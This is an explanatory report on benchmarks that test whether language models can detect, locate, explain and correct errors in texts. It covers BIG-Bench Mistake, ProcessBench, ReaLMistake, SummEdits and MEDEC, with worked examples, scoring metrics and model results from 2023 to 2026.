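# Benchmarks for detecting, locating and correcting errors in language model outputs

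## What are these benchmarks asking a model to do?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes, and people cannot check everything they write. One option is to have a model do the checking, and error-detection benchmarks measure how well this works. Each benchmark is a set of texts, some correct and some with errors, that researchers have already judged. They show the texts to a model and count how often its verdict matches theirs. The texts range from solutions to mathematics problems to hospital notes. The person or model that wrote a text is called its generator, and the model or method being tested is called the detector.

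However, "finding an error" can mean several things, and a model may do one well and another badly. An example makes the differences easier to see.

### One faulty solution, four tasks

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) includes a solution in numbered steps by PaLM 2, a Google model from that year, to the task of putting the words hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone and credulity in alphabetical order. Researchers call a written-out solution like this a trace. A slightly shortened version follows.

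1. The first letters are h for hypochlorite, p for ponderosa, p for phone and c for credulity.
2. So credulity comes first and hypochlorite second, with ponderosa and phone still tied.
3. The second letters of the tied pair are o for ponderosa and h for phone.
4. So phone comes before ponderosa, and the order is credulity, phone, ponderosa.
5. The sorted list is credulity, hypochlorite, phone, ponderosa.

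Step 4 loses the word hypochlorite. Step 5 puts it back without comment, so the final answer is right although the reasoning is not.

Detection means deciding whether the text contains any error. Here the correct output is "yes", but a detector that sorts the four words itself and compares results will output "no", because the last line is correct. Correct answers with false steps also occur outside toy puzzles. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 physics solutions from three leading models of 2026 and found 24 that reached the correct answer but contained a false step.

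Localisation means identifying where the error is. In BIG-Bench Mistake, the source of the sorting trace, the correct output for that trace is 4, and only an exact match counts. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) numbers the steps of its mathematical solutions from zero and uses −1 for a solution without errors, so its label for the same trace would be 3. A detector that answers "step 2" has detected the error but not located it. On average, the eight detectors that Yeadon and colleagues ran on their physics traces flagged 62% of the faulty traces but identified the right step in only 26%.

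Explanation means saying what is wrong at that place, here that the ordering omits hypochlorite. A detector could point to step 4 but give the wrong reason, such as that phone belongs after ponderosa. Explanations are hard to score because a correct one can be worded in many ways. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) had people sort more than 3,600 explanations into five grades: entirely correct, partially correct, missing, unrelated and incorrect. In one case, a news article refers to the baking-show judge Mary Berry as "she" and a summary says "he". GPT-4 identified the wrong pronoun, so its explanation was entirely correct. Claude 1.3 identified it too, but also objected to a statement about loyalty to the BBC that the article supports, so its explanation was only partially correct. Alpaca, a small open model, rightly called the summary inconsistent but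 wrongly claimed that the article never mentions Berry's announcement. Scoring only the yes-or-no verdict on consistency would give all three models the same mark. Human grading is slow, so *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) instead uses a second model to match the detector's written descriptions of errors against a reference list.

Correction means producing a repaired step, sentence or answer. For the sorting trace, that is a new step 4 with all four words in it. In mathematics, researchers often accept a correction if the new final answer is right, but that rule fails on this trace because the final answer was already right. Free text needs another method. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of clinical texts, requires three outputs: a flag of 0 or 1, the number of the faulty sentence, and a corrected sentence. It scores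 the corrected sentence by its similarity to a reference. In its sample case, the faulty sentence is "Methotrexate is given" and the reference is "Prednisone is given". A detector that proposed ibuprofen would be wrong but still match two words out of three. Similarity measures built on neural networks can have the same problem. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific falsehoods, reports that one such measure exceeded 0.85 for several models whose corrections were seldom right.

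A model can correct a wrong answer without recognising that it was wrong, by solving the problem again. A careful human proofreader, by contrast, needs to do each of the four tasks before the next. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed 29% of them when told to recheck. In a newer experiment with a far stronger model, *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to locate errors in other models' failed solutions and write replacement steps. A second OpenAI model audited 48 of the places GPT-6 Astra had marked. It confirmed 42 as real errors and accepted 33 of the 42 repairs, so about a fifth of the repairs failed even where the location was right. The auditor was itself a model, and it checked only places already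 marked, so the figures don't show how many errors GPT-6 Astra missed.

### Scoring a detector

Yes-or-no verdicts reduce to four counts. Take an invented test set of 100 texts, 60 of them faulty, which makes its error rate 60%.

| | Detector flags it | Detector leaves it unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty text | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Correct text | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Recall, which some papers call sensitivity, is the share of faulty texts that the detector flags, here 48 of 60, or 80%. Specificity is the share of correct texts that it leaves unflagged, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that contain an error, here 48 of 64, or 75%.

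F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / 1.55 ≈ 77%

Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of recall and specificity, here 70%. Guessing scores 50% on it whatever the error rate.

The choice among these measures affects how good a detector looks. A detector that flags all 100 texts has perfect recall, a precision of 60% and an F1 of 75%, nearly level with the detector in the table, although its verdicts carry no information. Only its balanced accuracy, 50%, reveals this. Some real models behave much like this. In the experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the faulty traces but left only 8% of the correct ones unflagged, for a balanced accuracy of 52.5%. Claude Fable 5 flagged fewer of the faulty traces, 73%, but left 96% of the correct ones unflagged and scored 84.4%. Ranking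 the two by recall alone would wrongly put DeepSeek V4 Flash first, and *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) warns that F1 can also rank models wrongly.

Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on the error rate of the test set. If only 10 of the 100 texts were faulty, a detector with the same recall of 80% and specificity of 60% would flag 8 faulty texts and 36 correct ones. Its precision would drop from 75% to 18%.

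ProcessBench adds a trap for the reader, because Zheng and colleagues use the name F1 for a different quantity. They compute one accuracy on the faulty solutions and another on the correct solutions, and their F1 is the harmonic mean of those two:

ProcessBench F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty) × (accuracy on correct) / (sum of the two)

The accuracy on correct solutions is specificity. The accuracy on faulty solutions is stricter than recall, since a flag on the wrong step counts as a miss. ProcessBench F1 does not use precision. Suppose the detector in the table named the right step in 30 of the 48 faulty texts it flagged. Its accuracy on faulty texts would be 30 of 60, or 50%. With a specificity of 60%, its ProcessBench F1 would be about 55%, compared with 77% under the usual definition of F1.

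Zheng and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of the two scores it combines, which penalises both detectors that flag every solution and detectors that flag none. Two small open models from 2024 show the effect on the grade-school problems in ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed every correct solution but located the error in only 7.7% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 14.3, where a plain average would have given it about 54. Llama 3 8B had the opposite problem, scoring 42.5% on faulty solutions but only 7.8% on correct ones, for an F1 of 13.1. A detector that tossed a coin for the verdict and then picked one of seven steps at random would score about 12.5%, so 50% is well above chance. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses this formula to report its ProcessBench results.

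### Natural and planted errors

A natural error is a mistake a generator makes without being asked to, as PaLM 2 did when it dropped hypochlorite. A planted error is one that a person or a model inserts on purpose.

Planting an error lets the researcher know where it is and keep the rest of the text sound. The experiment with human readers in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) required faulty traces in several layouts. Natural errors were too hard to control across them, so the experimenters altered correct traces and checked by hand that each contained exactly one intended mistake. Planting can also provide an error-free version of every faulty text. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* uses such pairs to test whether a detector can tell the altered note from the original. A detector that flags everything fails this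 test.

One objection to planted errors is that they may not be the errors that matter. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that artificial mistakes cannot test detection in realistic settings, and they built their benchmark, ReaLMistake, from the natural errors of GPT-4 and Llama 2. Yeadon and colleagues kept to natural errors for much the same reason. Using natural errors takes labour, because somebody has to find each one before it can serve as a test. For ReaLMistake, 14 annotators spent about 90 hours reading 900 answers.

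The two kinds of error are less distinct than the terms suggest. GPT-4 was not told to make mistakes for ReaLMistake, but Kamoi and colleagues designed the tasks to be hard for it, and about 62% of its answers contained an error. For SummEdits, by Laban and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo made small edits to summaries that annotators had already checked. These edits might or might not change the facts, so the annotators then decided which ones had introduced a contradiction. The errors count as planted because they come from deliberate changes to a sound text, even though some edits introduced no error.

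### Why the labels usually stop at the first error

BIG-Bench Mistake and ProcessBench both record only the earliest wrong step of a trace, because the steps after it can be hard to label. In the sorting example, the list in step 5 is in the right order but does not follow from step 4. Zheng and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a solution arrives at x = 2 where x should be 3, and the later lines do valid algebra with the wrong number. Annotators could disagree about whether such lines are correct, since the algebra is valid but useless to the solution, so for BIG-Bench Mistake they stopped reading at the first wrong step. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) goes further and deletes the rest of the trace.

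Yeadon and colleagues define the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and abandoning it does not count as an error, but a false statement made along the way does. They decided against marking the step most responsible for a wrong answer because that requires a second, less reliable judgement about cause and effect.

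Under the first-error rule, a detector that overlooks the first error but finds a genuine second one gets no credit, and the score doesn't measure whether a detector could find every mistake in a text. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler problem. A wrong step may look acceptable given the steps before it, and become apparent only when the next step fails to follow. A detector that reads from top to bottom will then flag the next step, which is scored as a miss.

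Annotators can label every step if they have a rule for steps that follow a mistake. In *AudioProcessBench*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) label all 23,497 steps in a collection of traces about sound recordings. A later step counts as wrong only if it introduces a new error, takes an earlier error as a factual premise, or reinforces the mistaken line of reasoning. A step that is valid in its immediate context is not counted as wrong just because an earlier step was.

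### Why researchers built them

A dispute in 2023 prompted this work. Several groups had reported that models gave better answers after reviewing their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) replied in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the gains on reasoning problems depended on telling the model when its answer was already right, and that accuracy fell without this help. Tyen and colleagues then split self-correction into finding a mistake and fixing it, and released BIG-Bench Mistake to test whether models could find mistakes. Models in 2023 did badly on it. Since then, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have far outperformed GPT-4 on the same benchmark, according to *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026).

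One motive for these benchmarks, the wish to use models to check other models' work, has outlasted the dispute. Zheng and colleagues present ProcessBench as work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that are too hard for most people to judge. Kamoi and colleagues have a more everyday aim, which is to reject or repair bad answers automatically. In medicine, text written by people also needs checking. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite a survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported a mistake in it.

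The five main benchmarks cover the four tasks unevenly. None of them scores explanation as a standard task. ReaLMistake includes the annotators' written explanations, but a detector's score depends only on its yes-or-no verdict. In BIG-Bench Mistake and ProcessBench, the localisation task also tests detection, because a model can answer "no error".

| Benchmark | Texts | Generator | Size | Source of errors | Subtasks |
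|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Mistake, by Tyen and colleagues | Traces for five symbolic tasks, such as word sorting | PaLM 2 | 2,186 traces | Natural | Localisation, with detection implied |
| ReaLMistake, by Kamoi and colleagues | Answers to three tasks: writing maths problems, checking facts, judging whether a question is answerable | GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B | 900 answers | Natural, on tasks designed to be hard | Detection |
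| SummEdits, by Laban and colleagues | Summaries in ten domains, from news to Shakespeare | GPT-3.5-turbo, editing verified summaries | 6,348 summaries | Planted by the editing model, labelled by people | Detection |
| MEDEC, by Ben Abacha and colleagues | Clinical texts | Medical exam scenarios and notes from three US hospital systems | 3,848 texts | Planted by medically trained annotators and medical students, at most one per text | Detection, localisation, correction |
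| ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues | Mathematical solutions, from grade school to Olympiad level | Twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families | 3,400 solutions | Natural | Localisation, with detection implied |

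## Can models find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning?

BIG-Bench Mistake tests whether models can locate errors in reasoning on problems that need no specialist knowledge. Tyen and colleagues chose five symbolic tasks from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. They wanted tasks where anyone could easily see a mistake and where PaLM 2 would naturally make many of them.

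| Task | What the solver must do | Traces | Traces with a mistake | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | Put a list of words in alphabetical order | 300 | 266 | 11.7 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Follow a series of swaps and say who ends up with what | 300 | 260 | 5.4 |
| Logical deduction | Work out the order of several objects from clues | 300 | 294 | 8.3 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Evaluate a long expression with nested brackets | 300 | 238 | 5.0 |
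| Dyck languages | Supply the closing brackets that complete a sequence | 986 | 650 | 24.5 |

### Building the benchmark

PaLM 2 wrote each trace one line at a time, and a program labelled the lines "Thought 1", "Thought 2" and so on, so that every mistake could be located by line number. People then marked the mistakes in the traces for four of the tasks. Because their time was expensive, Tyen and colleagues picked 300 traces per task, and they deliberately chose mostly traces with wrong final answers (255 of the 300, or 85%). The other 45 had right answers. In the logical deduction task, 294 of the 300 traces contain mistakes, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from faulty reasoning.

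The annotators had no training beyond written guidelines. They saw the question and the correct answer, and marked each step as right or wrong up to the first mistake. At least three people labelled each trace, and the majority label was used. Agreement was nearly perfect, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.979 for word sorting to 0.998 for shuffled objects. On this measure, 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Tyen and colleagues cite the high agreement as a sign that people find the task easy. It probably is easy, but the models had to do it without seeing the correct answer.

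A program did most of the labelling for Dyck languages. PaLM 2 worded these traces so uniformly that the program could generate the correct steps and compare the symbols line by line. It allowed for harmless differences, such as quotation marks around a bracket or two final steps merged into one.

### Three ways to ask for the mistake

Tyen and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, and Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 from Google. Every prompt included three worked examples and took one of three forms.

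- **Whole trace.** The model reads the complete solution and outputs the number of the first wrong step, or "No" if it finds no mistake.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the solution only up to a certain step and outputs "Yes" or "No" for whether that step is correct. The experimenters repeat this for every step and take the first "No" as the location of the mistake. The model does not see its own earlier verdicts.
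- **Step by step with reasoning.** The procedure is the same, but the model writes out its checks before each verdict. For an average Dyck trace, that means about 24 separate pieces of written reasoning.

GPT-4 did best, averaging 52.87% over the five tasks when it checked traces step by step. It averaged 39.80% when it checked whole traces and 43.40% when it reasoned about each step. GPT-4-Turbo reached 48.33% when checking step by step, and none of the other three models scored above 25% with any prompt.

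The weaker models often failed by accepting all the reasoning as correct. When GPT-3.5-Turbo read whole word-sorting traces, it accepted every correct one but located the mistake in none of the 266 faulty ones. PaLM 2, checking traces it had written itself, also accepted every correct one and located one of 266 mistakes.

Tyen and colleagues also trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to judge steps from four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each task held out in turn. The small model beat the large PaLM 2, which was given whole traces, on every task except logical deduction, where both scored below 7%. On Dyck languages, a task about matching brackets, it correctly located the mistake or recognized that there was none in 34% of traces, against 11% for the large model, although it had not trained on bracket problems. This suggests that some of the skill carries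 over from one kind of problem to another. The small model was still far too inaccurate to guide corrections reliably.

### Why checking every step raises false alarms

GPT-4's scores vary widely between tasks and between prompts, which its average doesn't show. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the percentage of faulty traces in which GPT-4 located the mistake, and the second is the percentage of correct traces that it marked as correct.

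| Task | Whole trace | Step by step | Step by step with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 28 / 88 | 39 / 82 | 31 / 59 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 59 / 83 | 63 / 83 | 92 / 80 |
| Logical deduction | 39 / 100 | 67 / 100 | 11 / 0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 42 / 53 | 42 / 47 | 45 / 27 |
| Dyck languages | 7 / 98 | 41 / 79 | 44 / 14 |

The second numbers mostly fall from left to right, though the drop from 100 to 0 in logical deduction is based on only six mistake-free traces. Tyen and colleagues suggest that the amount of output is responsible. A detector that checks 24 steps has 24 chances to raise a false alarm, compared with one chance when it gives a single verdict on the whole trace, and one false "No" is enough to mark the whole trace as wrong.

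Some arithmetic makes the effect concrete. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects a correct step with probability p, independently each time. The chance that a correct trace of n steps gets through is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, 79% of correct 24-step traces pass. If it wrongly flags 8%, 14% pass. These are GPT-4's two step-by-step figures for Dyck languages, so a detector can judge individual steps quite well and still reject most long, correct solutions.

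However, the number of verdicts can't fully explain the results, because both step-by-step prompts require the same number, yet GPT-4 accepted far fewer correct Dyck traces when it reasoned about each step. Tyen and colleagues note that reasoning produces several sentences per step rather than a single word, which may give the model more chances to find fault. They did not test this directly, and it doesn't explain the shuffled objects task, where written reasoning raised the share of mistakes located from 63% to 92% and barely lowered accuracy on correct traces.

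False alarms also lower scores on faulty traces, because only the first "No" counts. A detector that wrongly rejects step 2 gets no credit for correctly rejecting step 4.

The headline scores understate this problem because so few of the traces are correct. On Dyck languages, GPT-4 scored 44% step by step and 41% with reasoning. If half the traces had been correct, those scores would have been about 60% and 29%, and GPT-4 would have scored 53% by reading the whole trace. The published ranking could therefore mislead someone choosing a prompt for everyday use, where most steps may well be correct.

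Designers of newer systems face the same choice between missed mistakes and false alarms. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that splits a trace into sentences, works out which earlier sentences each one depends on, looks up factual claims on the web and passes logical steps to a theorem prover. If the web sources conflict or there are none, the pipeline flags the claim as an error. Chen and colleagues chose this rule to maximise recall, and they rely on a human user to dismiss the false alarms. On one sample in their small technical test, the pipeline had higher recall than a simple BIG-Bench prompt but lower precision.

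### The 2026 re-test

The scores for GPT-4 and its contemporaries are all out of date. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata reran BIG-Bench Mistake on more than a dozen reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, a paper mainly about disrupting models partway through their reasoning. Three of those models appear below, with all figures as percentages: QwQ-32B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba; gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI; and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

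| Task | GPT-4, whole trace | GPT-4, best of its three prompts | QwQ-32B | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 64.3 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 94.6 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Dyck languages | 17.1 | 44.3 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
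| Average | 39.8 | 58.2 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 83.7 |

The re-test compares the new models only with the first GPT-4 column, which repeats the whole-trace scores from 2023. GPT-4 scored higher with other prompts. Measured against GPT-4's best score on each task, the improvement on shuffled objects nearly disappears, and QwQ-32B scores slightly lower than GPT-4 on logical deduction. The gains on arithmetic and Dyck languages are large against any GPT-4 column.

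Both columns are imperfect baselines. Picking GPT-4's best prompt for each task after seeing the results overstates its accuracy, since nobody would know in advance which prompt to use. GPT-4 also had three worked examples in its prompt, while the reasoning models had none. These details don't change the overall conclusion, because GPT-4's best average with any one prompt was 52.9%, and o3's was 83.7%.

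The re-test includes two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which help separate the gain from reasoning from the gain from newer models being better in general. The Thinking version reasons at length before answering, and the Instruct version does not. Thinking scored 76.4% on arithmetic and 83.8% on shuffled objects, compared with 76.0% and 82.9% for Instruct, so extended reasoning made hardly any difference on those tasks. The gap was much larger on Dyck languages (38.1% to 15.2%) and word sorting (50.8% to 2.8%). On arithmetic, Instruct scored more than 30 points above GPT-4's best result, which suggests that part of the progress since 2023 has little to do with long reasoning.

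Model size also matters, though more on some tasks than others. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scored 88.2% on arithmetic, close to o3's score, but 19.6% on Dyck languages and 16.1% on word sorting.

The highest arithmetic scores are close together, with QwQ-32B, both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, o3 and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus all between 90.3% and 91.4%. Models of such different strength scored so similarly that the test itself may be keeping them below 100%. In the 2023 counts, 255 of the 300 arithmetic traces have a wrong final answer but only 238 have a labelled mistake, so at least 17 reach a wrong answer although the annotators marked every step correct. A detector that redid the sum would reasonably flag these traces and be marked wrong, which could lower its score by 5.7 percentage points, more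 than half of the shortfall. Some of the 17 answers may also have been right but in an unexpected format, because the scoring program accepted only exact matches.

### Why word sorting lags behind

On word sorting, o3 got more than a third of the traces wrong, even though the task is the easiest of the five to describe and o3 can put words in alphabetical order. The length of the traces doesn't explain the errors, since Dyck traces are twice as long and o3 scored 88.7% on them.

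Part of the gap may come from disagreement about what counts as a mistake. In the sorting trace from the previous section, PaLM 2 dropped the word "hypochlorite" when it wrote the step "credulity < phone < ponderosa". This step is true as a statement about alphabetical order, and is a mistake only if the reader expects every step to include the full list of words. A detector that takes the step literally will report no mistake. The annotators had guidelines to settle such cases, and the 2023 models had three examples to learn from, but the reasoning models in the re-test had no examples.

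This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 did have the examples and never scored above 44.3%. Models may also notice that a sorting trace has gone wrong but be unable to say where, and there is some evidence of this in GPT-4-Turbo's results. Tyen and colleagues tested how well a model's judgment of whether a trace contained any mistake predicted whether the final answer was wrong. They used an F1 score averaged over wrong and right answers, on which flagging every trace would score 78. GPT-4-Turbo scored 87.7 on word sorting, but it located the first mistake in only 33% of the faulty traces. A model can detect a wrong answer by sorting the words itself and comparing the results. Finding the first mistake is harder, because each step may list a dozen words with their letters and each letter's position in the alphabet, and a single error anywhere in the list counts as a mistake.

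Giving o3 the annotators' guidelines should close much of the gap if the problem is the definition of a mistake, but will do little if the problem is locating it. A breakdown of o3's wrong answers into missed mistakes, wrong locations and false alarms would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the published scores are only totals.

### Newer results and harder traces

The re-test includes none of the leading models of late 2026, and o3 was already well over a year old by then, so the scores probably understate what the best current models can do on these tasks.

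The other recent scores on BIG-Bench Mistake are for small open models. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop, locates the mistake in about 52% of faulty traces. That roughly matches GPT-4, which averaged about 50% on faulty traces in 2023 when checking step by step.

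Phan and colleagues then tried to make the models more critical without retraining them. They planted arithmetic errors in the models' own reasoning and recorded the internal activity when a model still reached the right answer. They then subtracted the activity recorded in runs without planted errors, and called the resulting pattern a critique vector. Adding this vector to Qwen3-4B's activity while it checked BIG-Bench Mistake traces raised the share of mistakes it located from 52% to 56%. In one arithmetic trace, a larger model based on DeepSeek-R1 had twice checked and accepted the claim that 7 + 2 + 20 is 30. With the critique vector added, it correctly computed the sum as 29. The adjustment also sometimes led Qwen3-4B to reject correct traces, though Phan and colleagues describe the loss as insignificant.

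A high score on BIG-Bench Mistake is limited evidence that a model can find the first wrong step, because a 2023 model made the benchmark's mistakes on simple puzzles. Google DeepMind built *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) after leading models passed 90% on an older selection of BIG-bench tasks. It includes its own version of the task of finding the first mistake in a Dyck trace. On that task, DeepSeek-R1 scored 56% and o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, scored 55%. GPT-4o, a leading non-reasoning model of 2024, scored 8%.

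*RiddleBench* (2025), a collection of 1,737 puzzles about such things as seating plans and family relationships, reports a more worrying result for QwQ-32B. When the model judged reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 that had led to wrong answers, it accepted the reasoning as sound in 45.2% of cases. In one case it praised the logical, step-by-step form of an argument whose opening premise was false, and did not solve the puzzle afresh. The model only had to detect errors, which should be easier than naming the exact step. Yet it had located mistakes in PaLM 2's traces with at least 90% accuracy on two of the five BIG-Bench tasks. DeepSeek-R1 is a much stronger generator than PaLM 2, so its mistakes may be harder to see. The puzzles also differ from the BIG-Bench tasks, and the experiment can't show how much each difference matters.

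Tyen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are "artificial and unrealistic for real-world applications", and say they accepted this to keep ambiguity and subjective judgement out of the labels.

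## Can models tell whether a realistic answer contains an error?

Word sorting makes good test material because people agree about what counts as a mistake. In many everyday uses of chatbots, they may disagree, for example about whether a summary leaves out something important. If they can't settle whether an answer is faulty, a detector can't be scored on it. Kamoi and colleagues designed ReaLMistake in early 2024 around tasks that are closer to ordinary use but still produce errors that careful readers agree on.

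The researchers first chose four kinds of error that they argued people can judge objectively: invalid reasoning, breaches of the instructions, misuse of a document supplied with the question, and false statements about the world. They then designed tasks on which GPT-4 would often make such errors, but a patient reader with high-school mathematics and access to Wikipedia could catch them. To make the tasks hard, they used long lists of requirements, comparisons between texts, and small mistakes hidden in questions.

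The benchmark has 420 answers by a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 480 by Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. About 62% of GPT-4's answers and 81% of Llama 2's contain an error.

### One item from each task

In the first task, the generator writes a maths problem and solves it, following a list of requirements. One prompt called for a problem about relative speed on a circular track, containing the phrase "Marla completes 32 laps around the track per hour". The solution had to involve division and rounding to the nearest whole number, and to include integers, fractions, and numbers with one and two decimal places. GPT-4 made the track 400 metres long, asked how far Marla runs in 2.5 hours, and correctly calculated 32 kilometres. The answer still contains errors, because the problem has only one runner and so doesn't involve relative speed, and the solution rounds nothing and includes no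 number with two decimal places.

The second task is fact-checking. The generator receives a Wikipedia sentence and excerpts from a web article, and must check every part of the sentence against the excerpts. One sentence stated that the rugby player Mick Adams was born in Widnes, England, and died aged 65 in Tamworth, Australia. The evidence was a BBC report of his death. GPT-4 wrote that the report confirmed his birth in Widnes but did not give the place of death, and concluded that it was unclear whether the evidence supported the sentence. However, the report mentions Widnes only as the team Adams captained, not as his birthplace. GPT-4 also never checked his age, and its verdict was wrong because the instructions required "not supported" if any part of the sentence lacked evidence.

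In the third task, the generator must answer a trivia question, or call it unanswerable if it contains a false statement or depends on events after a given date. One question was about the era of the Norwegian composer for whom the Grieg crater on Mars is named. GPT-4 answered that Edvard Grieg belonged to the Romantic era. The crater is on Mercury, so the question was unanswerable. Kamoi and colleagues had used GPT-4 to plant mistakes in many of these questions, but a generator's failure to notice them still counts as a natural error.

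### Labelling the answers

The 14 annotators were university staff and graduate students. Each practised on five difficult cases per task and received detailed feedback, and anyone who made major mistakes practised on five more. Training took about two weeks. One annotator then labelled each answer and another verified the label. Each answer took about six minutes.

Annotators could choose "not sure" if a mistake was too minor to count or the prompt itself was invalid. Kamoi and colleagues dropped these cases and answers whose errors fell outside the four categories, such as grammar mistakes. They removed only 3.8% of cases in all, which supports their view that the tasks leave little room for disagreement.

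Experts also acted as detectors on 35 answers from each of the six combinations of task and generator, and their average F1 was 95.7. They found almost all of Llama 2's errors but had more trouble with GPT-4's, and on GPT-4's maths problems they missed 18% of the faulty answers.

### What the detectors of 2024 missed

Kamoi and colleagues tested 12 models as detectors in February and March 2024. The table shows how three of them and the experts performed on GPT-4's answers. GPT-4-0125 is a later version of GPT-4 than the one that wrote the answers. Each cell gives recall and then precision, in per cent. The models' figures are averages over four prompts.

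| Task | GPT-4-0125 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing maths problems | 59.5 / 88.9 | 35.9 / 94.9 | 75.3 / 73.0 | 81.8 / 100 |
| Checking facts | 11.9 / 95.0 | 38.6 / 78.2 | 83.2 / 62.4 | 95.5 / 95.5 |
| Judging answerability | 12.6 / 88.2 | 26.4 / 74.9 | 79.3 / 65.2 | 86.4 / 95.0 |

GPT-4-0125 was usually right when it flagged an answer, but on the last two tasks it missed about seven out of eight faulty answers. Its F1 on fact-checking was 20.8, far below the 62.9 expected from random guessing. Llama 2 caught most of the faulty answers, but only because it flagged nearly every answer. About 63% of the fact-checking answers were faulty, so flagging answers at random would have given about the same precision as Llama 2's.

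The published figures imply that on fact-checking, Llama 2 passed only about 16% of the correct answers, for a balanced accuracy just under 50%, while GPT-4-0125 passed about 99%, for a balanced accuracy of 55%. Neither model was much better than chance at telling faulty answers from correct ones, so the 71-percentage-point difference in their recall mainly reflects how readily each flagged an answer.

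Responses to the Grieg question show both patterns. GPT-4-0125 and Claude 3 Opus repeated the claim that the crater is on Mars and judged the answer to be free of errors. Llama 2 flagged the answer, which counts as a successful detection, but partly on the absurd ground that the question treated a future event as past.

Across all 12 detectors, models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers, tended to have higher precision on GPT-4's answers. They also tended to have lower recall on fact-checking and answerability, with correlations between rating and recall of about −0.66. On maths problems, ratings had almost no relation to recall.

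GPT-4-0125 may have had low recall on the earlier GPT-4's answers because it tends to miss the same kinds of errors that model makes. On the same two tasks, it caught 55% and 62% of Llama 2's faulty answers, compared with about 12% of GPT-4's. This gap is probably not just due to Llama 2 making cruder errors, because Claude 3 Opus caught a smaller share of Llama 2's faulty answers than of GPT-4's (33% compared with 39% on fact-checking, and 13% compared with 26% on answerability). The evidence is only suggestive, since Kamoi and colleagues did not set out to test this idea and the comparison covers answers from only two models.

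*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found a similar result on a different kind of task, in which models had to click on items in images. It treated a disagreement between two attempts as a sign that the first was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 made 23 errors, of which its own second attempt exposed only 4 and a different model's attempt exposed 14.

### Attempts to raise recall

A detector that misses errors might catch more of them with a different prompt. Kamoi and colleagues compared an instruction to detect errors with an instruction to evaluate whether the answer was valid, keeping the definition of an error the same. Averaged over the 12 models, recall was 17 points higher with the instruction to detect errors. Reversing the order of the two possible verdicts in the prompt changed recall by 16 points with one wording and 27 with the other. The paper's main text and appendix differ on which order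 gave higher recall.

The effects of the two changes to the prompt's wording varied widely between models, with standard deviations above 20 points. Neither change had much effect on GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, the models that most needed higher recall. The changes also had no consistent effect on precision, which was the weaker models' main problem.

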